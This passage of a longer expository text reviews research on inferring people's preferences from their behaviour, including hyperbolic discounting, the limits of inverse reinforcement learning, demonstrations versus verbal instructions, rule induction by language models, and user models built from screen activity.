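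An assistant that assumes all mistakes are random slips will conclude that a user who files twelve monthly reports late in a row likes filing late. If he wanted to file on time and failed one month in five by chance, the probability of twelve late reports in a row would be 0.2¹², or about one in 244 million. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

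Economists' models often explain apparent randomness instead by assuming that the person sees things the observer doesn't, as Rawat and Rust describe. That adds a fourth possible explanation for the late reports. His hotel may send its invoices on the 10th, and he can't finish the report without them.

### The arithmetic of putting things off

Evans and colleagues modelled procrastination and temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. He prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes, he takes the $100 instead. The discount factor γ in an assistance game never produces such a reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of waiting.

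Suppose that filing the report costs the user 6 units of effort on the day he files it, and that the reimbursement, worth V, arrives a day later. With k = 1, filing today is worth V/2 − 6 to him, so he puts it off if V is less than 12. From today's perspective, filing tomorrow is worth V/3 − 3, which is better than never filing if V is more than 9. If V is 10, he books an hour for the report tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes he puts it off again. He can keep doing this until the finance department starts asking him for the report.

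If the assistant sees him book the hour and then leave it unused, it can infer that V is between 9 and 12. If its model left out discounting, it would compare V with 6, infer from the unfiled report that V is less than 6, and dismiss the booking as noise. The assistant would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the money is worth his effort, depending on which model it used to interpret the same actions.

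### Doughnuts and a vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on an imaginary town laid out as a grid. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch slightly closer to where she started. The model can explain her route by treating her as *naive*, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own temptation. She must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop.

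Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A sophisticated procrastinator might ask a colleague to sit with him until he has filed his report, which someone who simply preferred other work would have no reason to do.

To infer all this, the model starts with many possible people, each a combination of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and a level of random error. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each one is, much as the taxi model did with destinations.

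A person's actions often fit several combinations of preferences and beliefs, so we can't infer a single preference from them. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. If she was confident it was open, she was probably heading there and likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, we can't tell from her route whether she likes them.

In one example, someone goes to the doughnut shop on two trips and to the café on one. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistent choices infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because she took Beth's longer route on her trip to the café.

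The researchers then compared the model with people. When 120 people knew that the person in the town had accurate information and had previously favoured the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanations of the two routes. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model had the same top three explanations for each route as they did.

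Fifty people also judged the three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this may not be a real majority. The result still suggests that many people don't assume a person's most frequent choice is the one she values most. But agreement with human judges is a limited test of accuracy, because nobody can check what an imaginary person wanted, and people and the model could make the same error. Evans and colleagues also wanted a better standard.

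### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of mistake people could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't work out both the goal and the mistakes from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

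π = p(R)

The planner p contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only π and has to find the right p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up.

Three absurd pairs always fit. This is how they explain a day on which the user leaves his report unfiled, with a sensible pair for comparison:

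| Planner | Reward | What an assistant pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Leave the report, as he does |
| Perverse: picks the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | File it, and do the opposite of whatever else he does |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and acts as he acts | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
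| Procrastinating | The value of the reimbursement, less the effort | File it |

An assistant using the perverse pair would give good advice about the report, but only because it would treat everything he does as a mistake. For the same reason, it would also cancel the holiday he has just booked.

Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the absurd pairs are built from his whole policy and predict his behaviour perfectly in every situation. The indifferent planner fits his behaviour when paired with any reward function, not only zero, so his behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

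Every sensible explanation of a person's behavior has an opposite that fits equally well. For any planner p, define a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed planner with the opposite reward produces the same behavior π. If "he wants the money and procrastinates" fits, so does "he wants to avoid the money but mistakenly pursues it, with the same delays".

Opposite goals can also produce the same action in less contrived cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe her hand is better, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe his hand is better, judging by his confident manner. Most of us could tell which she wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people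 behave.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Suppose the shortest program for the user's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour, and this takes perhaps 100 bits of extra code. So no pair that fits can be shorter than about 9,900 bits, or it would give a program for the behaviour shorter than 10,000 bits. The absurd pairs can be built from the shortest program with a similar amount of extra code, so they are at most about 10,100 bits long and among the simplest pairs that fit. The mirror image of a sensible pair also differs from it in length by only a few instructions.

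Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the right pair is much longer, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Their claim about length is a conjecture, which they support with examples but don't prove.

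The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the right pair would then be roughly as simple as the absurd ones, and simplicity still wouldn't select it. The argument is weaker where it relies on the definition of a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but they would already need to know which pair was right.

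### What the argument leaves open

If the assistant only has to predict or copy the user, it doesn't need to know which pair is correct, since all the pairs give the same behaviour. The problem arises when it tries to do better than the user, for example by filing the report on time.

Even then, the argument shows only that some assumption is necessary, not that it has to be elaborate. People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They write that their result is "no reason for despair". If the assistant's designer assumes that people would generally rather have their money back, the mirror image becomes very unlikely. The assistant can still learn from watching, but that assumption comes from the designer,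 not the record.

Some assumptions about human error also improve predictions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assumed that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number varies with the situation. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. In episodes kept out of training, their model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. The rewards it learned were consistent with the standard method's, so the gain seems to have come mainly from the better planner. The result is therefore good evidence about how people plan, but weaker evidence about what they want, because even the absurd pairs predict behaviour perfectly.

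Designers could also try to learn a person's errors instead of assuming them. If the assistant knows what someone wants in a few tasks, it can learn from those how he plans and apply that to other tasks. Suppose the user puts off a form that takes 6 units of effort and brings a reward of 10 the next day. Then 10/(1 + k) is less than 6, so k is more than 0.67. If he immediately does a similar form with a reward of 15, k is less than 1.5. The assistant can use that range to interpret the late expense reports, provided he plans the same way for both.

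Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. They concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. The system still learns mostly by observation, but someone has to tell it the goals of the practice tasks.

Seeing the user in different circumstances would also help. Suppose his company introduces a one-minute form, which takes 1 unit of effort. A procrastinator with V = 10 now files at once, because 10/2 − 1 is positive. Someone who has the date wrong still files on the 12th. If the company instead keeps the old form and sends everyone a reminder of the deadline, the person with the wrong date starts filing on time and the procrastinator doesn't. Someone who hardly cares about the money files late in both cases. The assistant learns this purely by watching,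 though it may have to wait a long time for such changes. The changes separate the explanations only because the assistant is considering a short list of them. The absurd pairs would also fit his behaviour under both changes.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Even after a designer chooses a planner, several rewards may fit the behaviour. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. The planner may also be inaccurate, which they call *misspecification*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the consequences of both for the most common models.

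If we assume that people always act optimally, their behaviour shows which action is best but usually not how the others rank. For example, if someone always files on the 1st, we can't tell whether he would rather file on the 12th or never. In the *Boltzmann* model, people are more likely to take an action the more valuable it is, so the frequency of each mistake is informative, as it was for the driver's toll roads. If this model is accurate, enough data determine the ranking of every possible policy in the environment where the person was observed.

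The ranking may not carry over to a new environment. Suppose the finance department approves 90% of reports and rejects 10%. A person who gets 1 unit of reward from an approval and 0 from a rejection expects 0.9 from filing. Someone who gets 0 from an approval and 9 from a rejection also expects 0.9, so the two behave identically. If approvals rise to 99%, filing is worth 0.99 to the first person and only 0.09 to the second. With more extreme rewards, a much smaller change in the approval rate can make the expected rewards differ. Rewards of −99 for approval and 900 for rejection also average 0.9 at the original rate, but they average −9.09 if approvals rise to 91%.

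A wrong discount factor can do similar damage. Suppose a reward function gives the user a bonus of 90 for opening the form and a penalty of 100 for closing it one step later. If γ is 0.9, the two cancel, so the assistant can't tell from his behaviour whether they are there. If it then plans with γ = 0.99, it calculates a net loss of 9 and avoids opening the form. His behaviour doesn't limit the size of the bonus, so a tiny error in γ can cause a large mistake. This matters for the user with the late reports, because the standard models use a constant γ and people seem to discount hyperbolically.

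Errors in the planner itself vary more in their effects. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), the optimal model tolerates no error, but the Boltzmann model can still identify the best policies for a person who isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as he takes the best action more often than any other. A procrastinator who has filed late twelve times out of twelve doesn't meet that condition.

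These are worst-case results that cover every conceivable reward function. Skalse and Abate note that some of the negative results may disappear if we can restrict the possible rewards. They also prove that small changes in the observed policy can lead to very different inferred rewards, but the proof relies on people who care very little about anything, which they consider unlikely. Chan and colleagues, whom they cite, found in experiments that a wrong model of the person could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the model improved. So a designer who adds procrastination to the model can reasonably expect better answers, though they aren't guaranteed.

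### People who are still learning

Some people make mistakes because they are new to a task. A new employee might file late for three months, learn the deadline and file on time from then on. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer while someone is still finding out what works. Their example is a user of a film service who tries several genres before deciding he likes thrillers most.

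They first assume only that the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that his average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The service can then do well by recommending whatever he chose last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 to him and he loses at most 20 in total by experimenting, the service's recommendations lose him at most 21. But the service can't reliably learn how much he likes everything else. Once he watches only thrillers, his choices don't show whether he prefers comedies to dramas.

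The service can learn more if the viewer's choices become Boltzmann-rational as his estimates improve. If he settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, the ratios between these percentages show how much more he likes one genre than another, as they did with the driver's toll roads. His early experiments become a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards in this way, apart from a constant, if it knows how strongly the viewer favours the better option.

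This is still learning by observation, with an assumption about how people improve. That assumption fits the new employee but not someone who has been wrong about the deadline for a year, because nothing he sees corrects his mistake. With either method, the assistant would treat his settled habit as a sign of what he wants.

### Several people, none of them perfect

The assistant could also watch the user's colleagues. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, collect all the reward functions that are consistent with the behaviour of several imperfect people. For each person, someone has to set a limit on how far their behaviour could fall short of the best possible. Suppose one colleague always files late, and the company is sure that this is at most $20 a month worse than the best way of filing. Another files every day, which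 is at most $5 worse. The method discards every reward function that breaks either limit, such as one in which filing late costs $30.

Each new person can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set can shrink towards the right rewards even if nobody performs the task well, provided the people cover enough different behaviour and the declared limits are tight. Methods that look for the most likely reward tend to score an action highly because people do it often, and this approach avoids that weakness. For example, if everyone in an office files late, a most-likely-reward method may infer that filing late is the goal.

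The data still come from observation, but the company declares the limits. If it declares a limit that is too small, the method discards the correct reward. The set also usually contains some useless rewards, including one that scores every action equally, so the researchers had to add further rules for choosing a reward from the set.

### New settings and unseen beliefs

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems with a medical example. An AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well each works for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. They may be unable to predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

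About 40% of the usual patients already have that blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of them and treatment B for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so the AI might believe anything about their response. If everyone took the drug, A could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients and B for 20% to 80%. The AI might therefore believe that A is up to 80 percentage points better or up to 40 points worse, and an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

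The observer can do better when the new setting resembles the old one. If nine-tenths of the usual patients already had the right blood pressure, with the same pattern of results, A would work for 90–100% and B for 45–55%. The AI would then have to choose A. Bellot and colleagues derive general conditions for ruling out some, or all but one, of an agent's choices in this way.

The same gap exists for people. If the user's company announces that it will refuse late claims, what he does next depends on whether he believes the announcement, and a year of late reports under the old rules doesn't show whether he will.

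The assistant could ask him, though it would then no longer be learning only by watching. Asking "When do you think this is due?" would reveal in one exchange whether he has the wrong date. Asking is less likely to settle whether he procrastinates or really prefers other work. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that even the order of questions can change what they say about their values. His answer is also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret, which requires assuming that he is honest and knows his own mind. People make that assumption about each other every day, and it is much weaker than assuming that he never makes a mistake.

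## Demonstrations compared with instructions in words

The Pittsburgh taxi drivers were trying to reach an address, not to show how much they disliked left turns, and people act differently when they want somebody to learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is only making dinner works as efficiently as she safely can. With a beginner beside her, she may wash her hands in full view after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner realises raw meat mustn't touch other food.

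### Showing a task and doing it

Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a model with three layers:

1. Someone who is just doing the task takes better actions more often, as in the Boltzmann model. This gives P_doing(j | R), the probability of trajectory j if the reward function is R.
2. An observer who sees j uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each reward function is, P_observing(R | j).
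3. Someone who is showing the task favours trajectories that would lead such an observer to the right reward function:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum covers every trajectory j′ the teacher could choose. If α is 0, she picks one at random, and as α grows, she becomes more likely to pick the most informative one.

Suppose someone wants to reach the top right-hand corner of a grid, and going up first is as quick as going right first. Another possible goal is the bottom right-hand corner. People who want the top corner take each route half the time. People who want the bottom corner sometimes take these routes by mistake, going right first 10% of the time and up first 2%. If both goals are equally likely at the start, an observer who sees the right-first route gives the top corner a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. For the up-first route, the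 probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or 96%. Someone who only wants to reach the top corner has no reason to prefer either route, but a teacher goes up first 54% of the time if α is 1, and 81% if α is 10.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the goal. They asked the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner did. For two of the goals, the model predicted which way a teacher would approach. People showing a partner the goal used that approach in 1.82 rounds out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. Some of those showing also swerved on their way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

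The second experiment was closer to learning a task's conditions. Another 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Those who were just doing the task took an efficient route to the finish. If that route misses the purple tiles, an observer can't tell whether purple is safe. The people in the other group knew that a partner would watch them and then use what they showed to cross a different grid. They went out of their way to step on the safe colours and moved back and forth across the boundaries between them. On average they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the first group, and they scored just as many points.

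Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which treats every route as a plain attempt to score points. It still recovered the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. It may have helped that the researchers didn't let the algorithm give any colour a positive reward. Otherwise, it might have given purple a positive reward when someone kept stepping back onto purple tiles.

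A trace contains only the efficient way to do the task, because the clerk has no reason to handle her invoices in a roundabout way just to make her rule clearer.

### When words beat demonstrations

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared showing with telling in an online two-player game. The learner steered a character around a screen and had eight seconds to collect objects. These were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. Each kind was worth +1 or −1, but only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

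The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". Intermediate rules combined two features. For example, the good objects might be the solid pink shapes and the hollow blue ones. The hardest rules used all three features.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners did better with words than with demonstrations, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the rule. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with words for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

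People who learned from demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple. If the teacher mostly picked up triangles, a learner might decide that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. The evidence for this tendency was fairly weak, but it would be a problem in the clerk's assistant, because the simplest rule that roughly fits her work leaves out the electricity bill.

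The demonstrations in this game weren't especially helpful. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most of the teachers were doing the task rather than showing it in Ho and colleagues' sense. Eight seconds probably left little time for instructive detours. The comparison may underestimate what a skilled demonstrator can do, though most people who teach an office assistant won't be skilled demonstrators. They may not notice that their demonstrations are unhelpful, because with the intermediate rules, demonstrators thought the game was easy while their learners found it hard.

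### Words depend on a shared view

The second experiment also tested why words had worked so well. Some teachers could see which objects were good, but not their colour, shape or fill. They couldn't type "blue triangles", so they described positions on the screen, which changed in the next round. Their learners did much worse, while demonstrations worked about as well as before.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had found the same thing in an earlier version of the game, with these average scores:

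| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Players with no teacher also averaged 59, so on average the messages didn't help when the two people saw different things. Players who could see the values themselves averaged 168, which means neither kind of teaching conveyed the whole rule.

An assistant often sees different information from its user. Suppose a clerk tells an assistant that reads invoices from a database to "send the amber ones to my manager". If the colour appears only on her screen, the assistant can't tell which invoices she means. Watching her send them would still give it examples, each with the amount and supplier recorded in the database. People usually clear up such misunderstandings by talking, but the learners in both studies couldn't reply.

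### Instructions for the structure, demonstrations for the numbers

A teacher can also use both methods at once. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, had people teach a car in a racing game, and gave words and demonstrations different jobs:

1. The user types an instruction, such as "slow down before turns". A language model works out which features of the car and the road matter and how they should affect the controls.
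2. The language model writes this structure as a short program that contains adjustable numbers.
3. The user drives, and behavioural cloning adjusts the numbers until the program's steering, accelerator and brake match the user's as closely as possible.
4. The user reads a summary of the program's strategy, watches it drive, and adds or removes instructions and demonstrations.

For example, an instruction to keep a steady speed could produce the structure

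accelerator = w × (target speed − current speed)

If cloning sets the target at 60 and w at 0.01, then for a car travelling at 40 the program sets the accelerator to 0.01 × (60 − 40) = 0.2. The program can't learn to speed up whenever the road bends left, even if the user happened to do so in every demonstration, because its structure doesn't connect the accelerator to bends in the road. This gives it some protection against causal confusion.

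Combining instructions and demonstrations in the same way would help with the clerk's two rules. If she says "I send large invoices to my manager", the assistant can rule out the explanation that she refers invoices from new suppliers, though it still doesn't know what counts as large. It could then infer the threshold from her records.

Zhu, Oh and Simmons tested the system on 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and half gave demonstrations alone to an ordinary neural network. Under normal conditions on the track they had trained on, both groups' cars reached an average speed of about 50. The researchers had six hypotheses about how InterPReT would compare:

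| Hypothesis about InterPReT | Result |
|---|---|
| It needs fewer demonstrations for similar performance | Held: about 5,500 against 9,700, apparently counted in time steps |
| It does better on new tracks | Held: average speed 8.1 higher |
| It does better from awkward starting positions | Held: 8.5 higher |
| It does better when the controls are noisy | Held: 11.0 higher |
| Users think it performs better | Held for the training track, but not for new tracks |
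| It is no harder to use | Held |

Going by the time steps in their demonstrations, the InterPReT users drove for less than four minutes on average and the others for about six and a half. The fifth hypothesis partly failed, as users didn't realise how much better their cars would cope with new tracks. They may also misjudge when an assistant is ready to work alone.

The language model's own knowledge of driving doesn't explain the improvement. The cars did worse when the researchers had the model write a structure without the users' instructions and fitted it to the same demonstrations. They also did worse when the researchers used the instructions only to choose the inputs for an ordinary network. This comparison slightly favours the full system, though, because people had chosen those demonstrations while watching the full system's mistakes.

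InterPReT can't use words to correct a demonstration. If someone types "go fast" but drives slowly, the program learns that "fast" means that slow speed. Similarly, if a user who files his expenses late told such a system that he files "on time", it would learn from his record that "on time" means the 12th.

### What experts and ordinary speakers leave out

All of these methods need the teacher's words to contain the important parts of the task, but experts often leave some out. *Cognitive task analysis* uses interviews to draw out the knowledge behind skilled work, including the decisions. Researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, then interviewed them in this way and identified 26 steps and 16 points that required judgement. While teaching, one of the surgeons had described only half of the steps and fewer than half of the decisions.

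In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) used the same approach with three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. The paper attributes such omissions to automation, meaning that experts have done the procedure so often that they no longer think about parts of it. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports that research in various fields has found that experts leave out critical information about their judgements and decisions. Decisions are also hard to learn from a film, which shows what the surgeon did but not the alternatives she rejected.

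Three surgeons are too few for a reliable percentage. The method probably understates the problem, though, because the checklist came from interviews with experts. Anything they couldn't put into words, even when questioned properly, is missing from both the checklist and the lesson.

Ordinary speakers leave things out for a different reason, which is that they expect the listener to fill in the gaps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl, and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Xu and Wu divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked how much of this the 750 instructions contained:

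| | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Required details mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Required details stated directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separately described manipulations, as a share of events | 100% | 21% |

Suppose there are two yellow objects and two blue ones on a table, and someone says to put the yellow things in the left bin and the blue things in the right one. The instruction describes two manipulations, but the task requires four. A person who can see the table will have no trouble following it. "I want the objects sorted by color" describes none of the four separately, and most people would still understand it.

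Instructions that people write for each other are less clear to robots. Xu and Wu tested robot controllers that take instructions in words on 120 simulated tasks. A language model wrote the instructions in the various forms people use. The best controller, π0.5, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination, 33.5% when it described the desired result, and 22.8% when it gave only the person's intention. Leaving out which objects or places the speaker meant lowered success by 11.1 percentage points, but describing them in a way that required looking at the scene lowered it by only 2.8. The people in the study were writing for other people, so they might have been more explicit with a robot.

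Complete instructions weren't enough either. On tasks with several steps, another controller, π0-FAST, succeeded 8.2% of the time when it received all the steps at once and 19.5% when it received the same steps one at a time.

A listener can recover most of what the sorter left out by looking at the table or asking a question. But the surgeon may not notice that she has left anything out, so she needs an interviewer or a recording to prompt her to explain what she did at each point. Some products now ask people to narrate recordings of their screens, so the recording shows steps that the narrator forgets to mention.

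### Answering correctly without stating the rule

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and O'Brien and colleagues tested it with their altered arithmetic. If a prompt contains fifty invoices marked "pay" or "refer", the model can mark the next one. In 2022, Honovich, Shaham, Bowman and Levy introduced a related exercise called *instruction induction*, in which the model sees a few examples and has to write the instruction that produced them. For the clerk's invoices, it would ideally write "refer anything over $5,000".

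A written rule is useful because the clerk can read it, correct the number and give it to a colleague. Lau's system administrators would have welcomed written rules, since they could only find out what a learned procedure did by running it. But reading the rule is a good check only if the model's answers follow it.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested whether they do. Each case in their puzzles had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and at most three or four of them affected the answer. Some rules required every condition to hold, some required any one of them, and some required a minimum number. In an office, a rule of the last kind might be to refer an invoice if at least two of three things are high: the amount, the discount and the number of items. The models were given 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule, so ambiguous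 data couldn't explain any failure.

Four open models gave the right answer for 67–83% of new cases. Liu and colleagues then asked the models to state the rule and applied the written rules to the same cases. The written rules were right only 50–63% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They also reversed about a third of the models' original correct answers. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so they could apply a rule they had failed to work out.

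Their usual mistake was to include too many attributes. None of the written rules had exactly the right set, and on average they listed nearly all the attributes. Unnecessary conditions can make a rule almost useless. Suppose a correct rule requires three conditions, and a model adds four more, each of which independently holds in two-thirds of cases. The longer rule accepts only (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of the cases it should. If half the test cases should be accepted, it gets about 20% of that half right and all of the other half, for an overall accuracy of about 60%.

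Hints helped when they were complete. Given the right attributes and the right levels for each, the models recovered 81–100% of the rules that required either all of the conditions or any one of them. But when Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each attribute, recovery of the "any one" rules fell to 0–38%. An assistant could similarly fail to infer a clerk's rule if her description of it is only nearly correct and the assistant trusts that description over her records.

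These were older models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and current ones may do better. The training results are more general evidence that predicting and stating are separate skills. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules that require a minimum number of conditions:

| Training | Correct answers on new cases | Rules fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
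| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and answering cases | 98% | 97% |

After training only on stating rules, the model could nearly always write the correct rule from the examples, but its direct answers were no better than guesses. Training on both stating rules and answering directly fixed this, and both skills carried over to the two kinds of rule that weren't in the training data.

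A learner can answer correctly without having a rule to state. Kozierok and Maes's calendar assistant worked from similar past cases and never formed a rule. A learner can also do well with a wrong rule, such as "pay everything" when the clerk's exceptions are rare. To state the correct rule, the learner has to separate the features that matter from those that only happened to occur with them, and a test on similar cases hardly requires this.

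General knowledge can make a rule easier to state. In *From Operation to Cognition*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a system that watches someone perform a computer task once, such as looking up a keyword and writing a short summary of what they find. A language model then writes down how each step depends on earlier ones, for instance that the user typed a summary of the paragraph she had just selected. When the goal changed, the system completed 79.5% of tasks with these written links and 33.3% without them. Most people would guess the same links, because they know why someone selects a paragraph before writing a summary. Liu and colleagues' rules were arbitrary, so the models could infer them only from the examples. A company's $5,000 limit is similarly arbitrary.

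### Hiding the rule during training

A model given both examples and a stated rule may learn to rely on the rule and ignore the examples. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Visual In-Context Learning by Removing Textual Shortcuts*, found this in models that work with pictures. On two tasks that Qwen3-VL-8B had to learn from example images with answers, it scored 78.3% when the prompt also described the task and 44.8% when the prompt only told it to look at the examples. The model could recognize what the images showed, since it scored almost 100% when it first described them in words and then worked from the descriptions.

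Shabtay and colleagues built a training set of 23,578 puzzles about shapes, grids and simple arithmetic. Each puzzle had one to five example images with answers, and the text never stated the rule. They also trained a second copy of the model on the same puzzles with the rule written in the prompt. Neither copy saw the rule in the final test, which used different tasks:

| Training | Score with two examples | Score with four examples |
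|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Rule stated | 69.6% (+12.1) | 78.9% (+12.3) |
| Rule hidden | 74.5% (+17.0) | 88.6% (+22.0) |

Stating the rule in training cut the gain by more than a quarter with two examples and by almost half with four. With four examples, shuffling the answers among the example images lowered the score of the model trained on hidden rules by 52.3 points, compared with 42.8 for the copy trained on stated rules and 30.9 for the untrained model. The model trained on hidden rules therefore relied more than the others on which answer went with which image.

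The reverse happened with the robots that ignored their written instructions because the camera image was enough to predict the right action. In both cases, the model learned to use only the source that made the training task easier.

It still makes sense to give instructions to an assistant that already has a job to do, since the untrained model did far better when the prompt described the task. The case for leaving some instructions out applies when developers are training a model to learn from examples. If every recording in the training data comes with a full explanation, the model may learn to read explanations and get little practice at working out an unstated rule from what people do.

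A model that learns more from examples is also more vulnerable to bad ones. When Shabtay and colleagues replaced the four examples with ones that followed a different rule, the untrained model's score fell by 50.2 points, while the model trained on hidden rules fell by 78.6 points, to 10%.

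## Predicting what computer and phone users will do next

An assistant that watches someone's ordinary computer use has no teacher and often no clear task to learn. The user may answer an email, read a recipe, fix a bug and go back to the recipe, without marking where each task begins and ends. CAP avoided this problem by predicting only a few details of meetings, and even then it was right only about half the time. Two systems from Stanford University take in whatever is on the screen. The General User Model writes statements about the user, and LongNAP predicts the user's next few actions.

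### From screenshots to statements about a person

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe the General User Model (GUM) as a collection of sentences about one person, each with a confidence score. It works in five steps:

1. When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot. A model that can read images writes out what is on the screen and what the user has been doing over the last few frames.
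2. A filter removes material that the user would probably want to keep private.
3. A language model writes down how the observation relates to the user, then a statement about the user, then a score from 1 to 10 for how well the evidence supports it. Its instructions tell it to be cautious, since the user may only have glanced at an application. It also estimates how fast the statement will go out of date, because "is eating ice cream" won't stay true for as long as "is a PhD student".
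4. The program searches for earlier statements that share words with the new one, favouring those that are still fresh and that differ from each other. A language model then sorts them into identical, related and unrelated.
5. If an earlier statement is related, the language model rewrites it in the light of the new evidence and gives it a new score.

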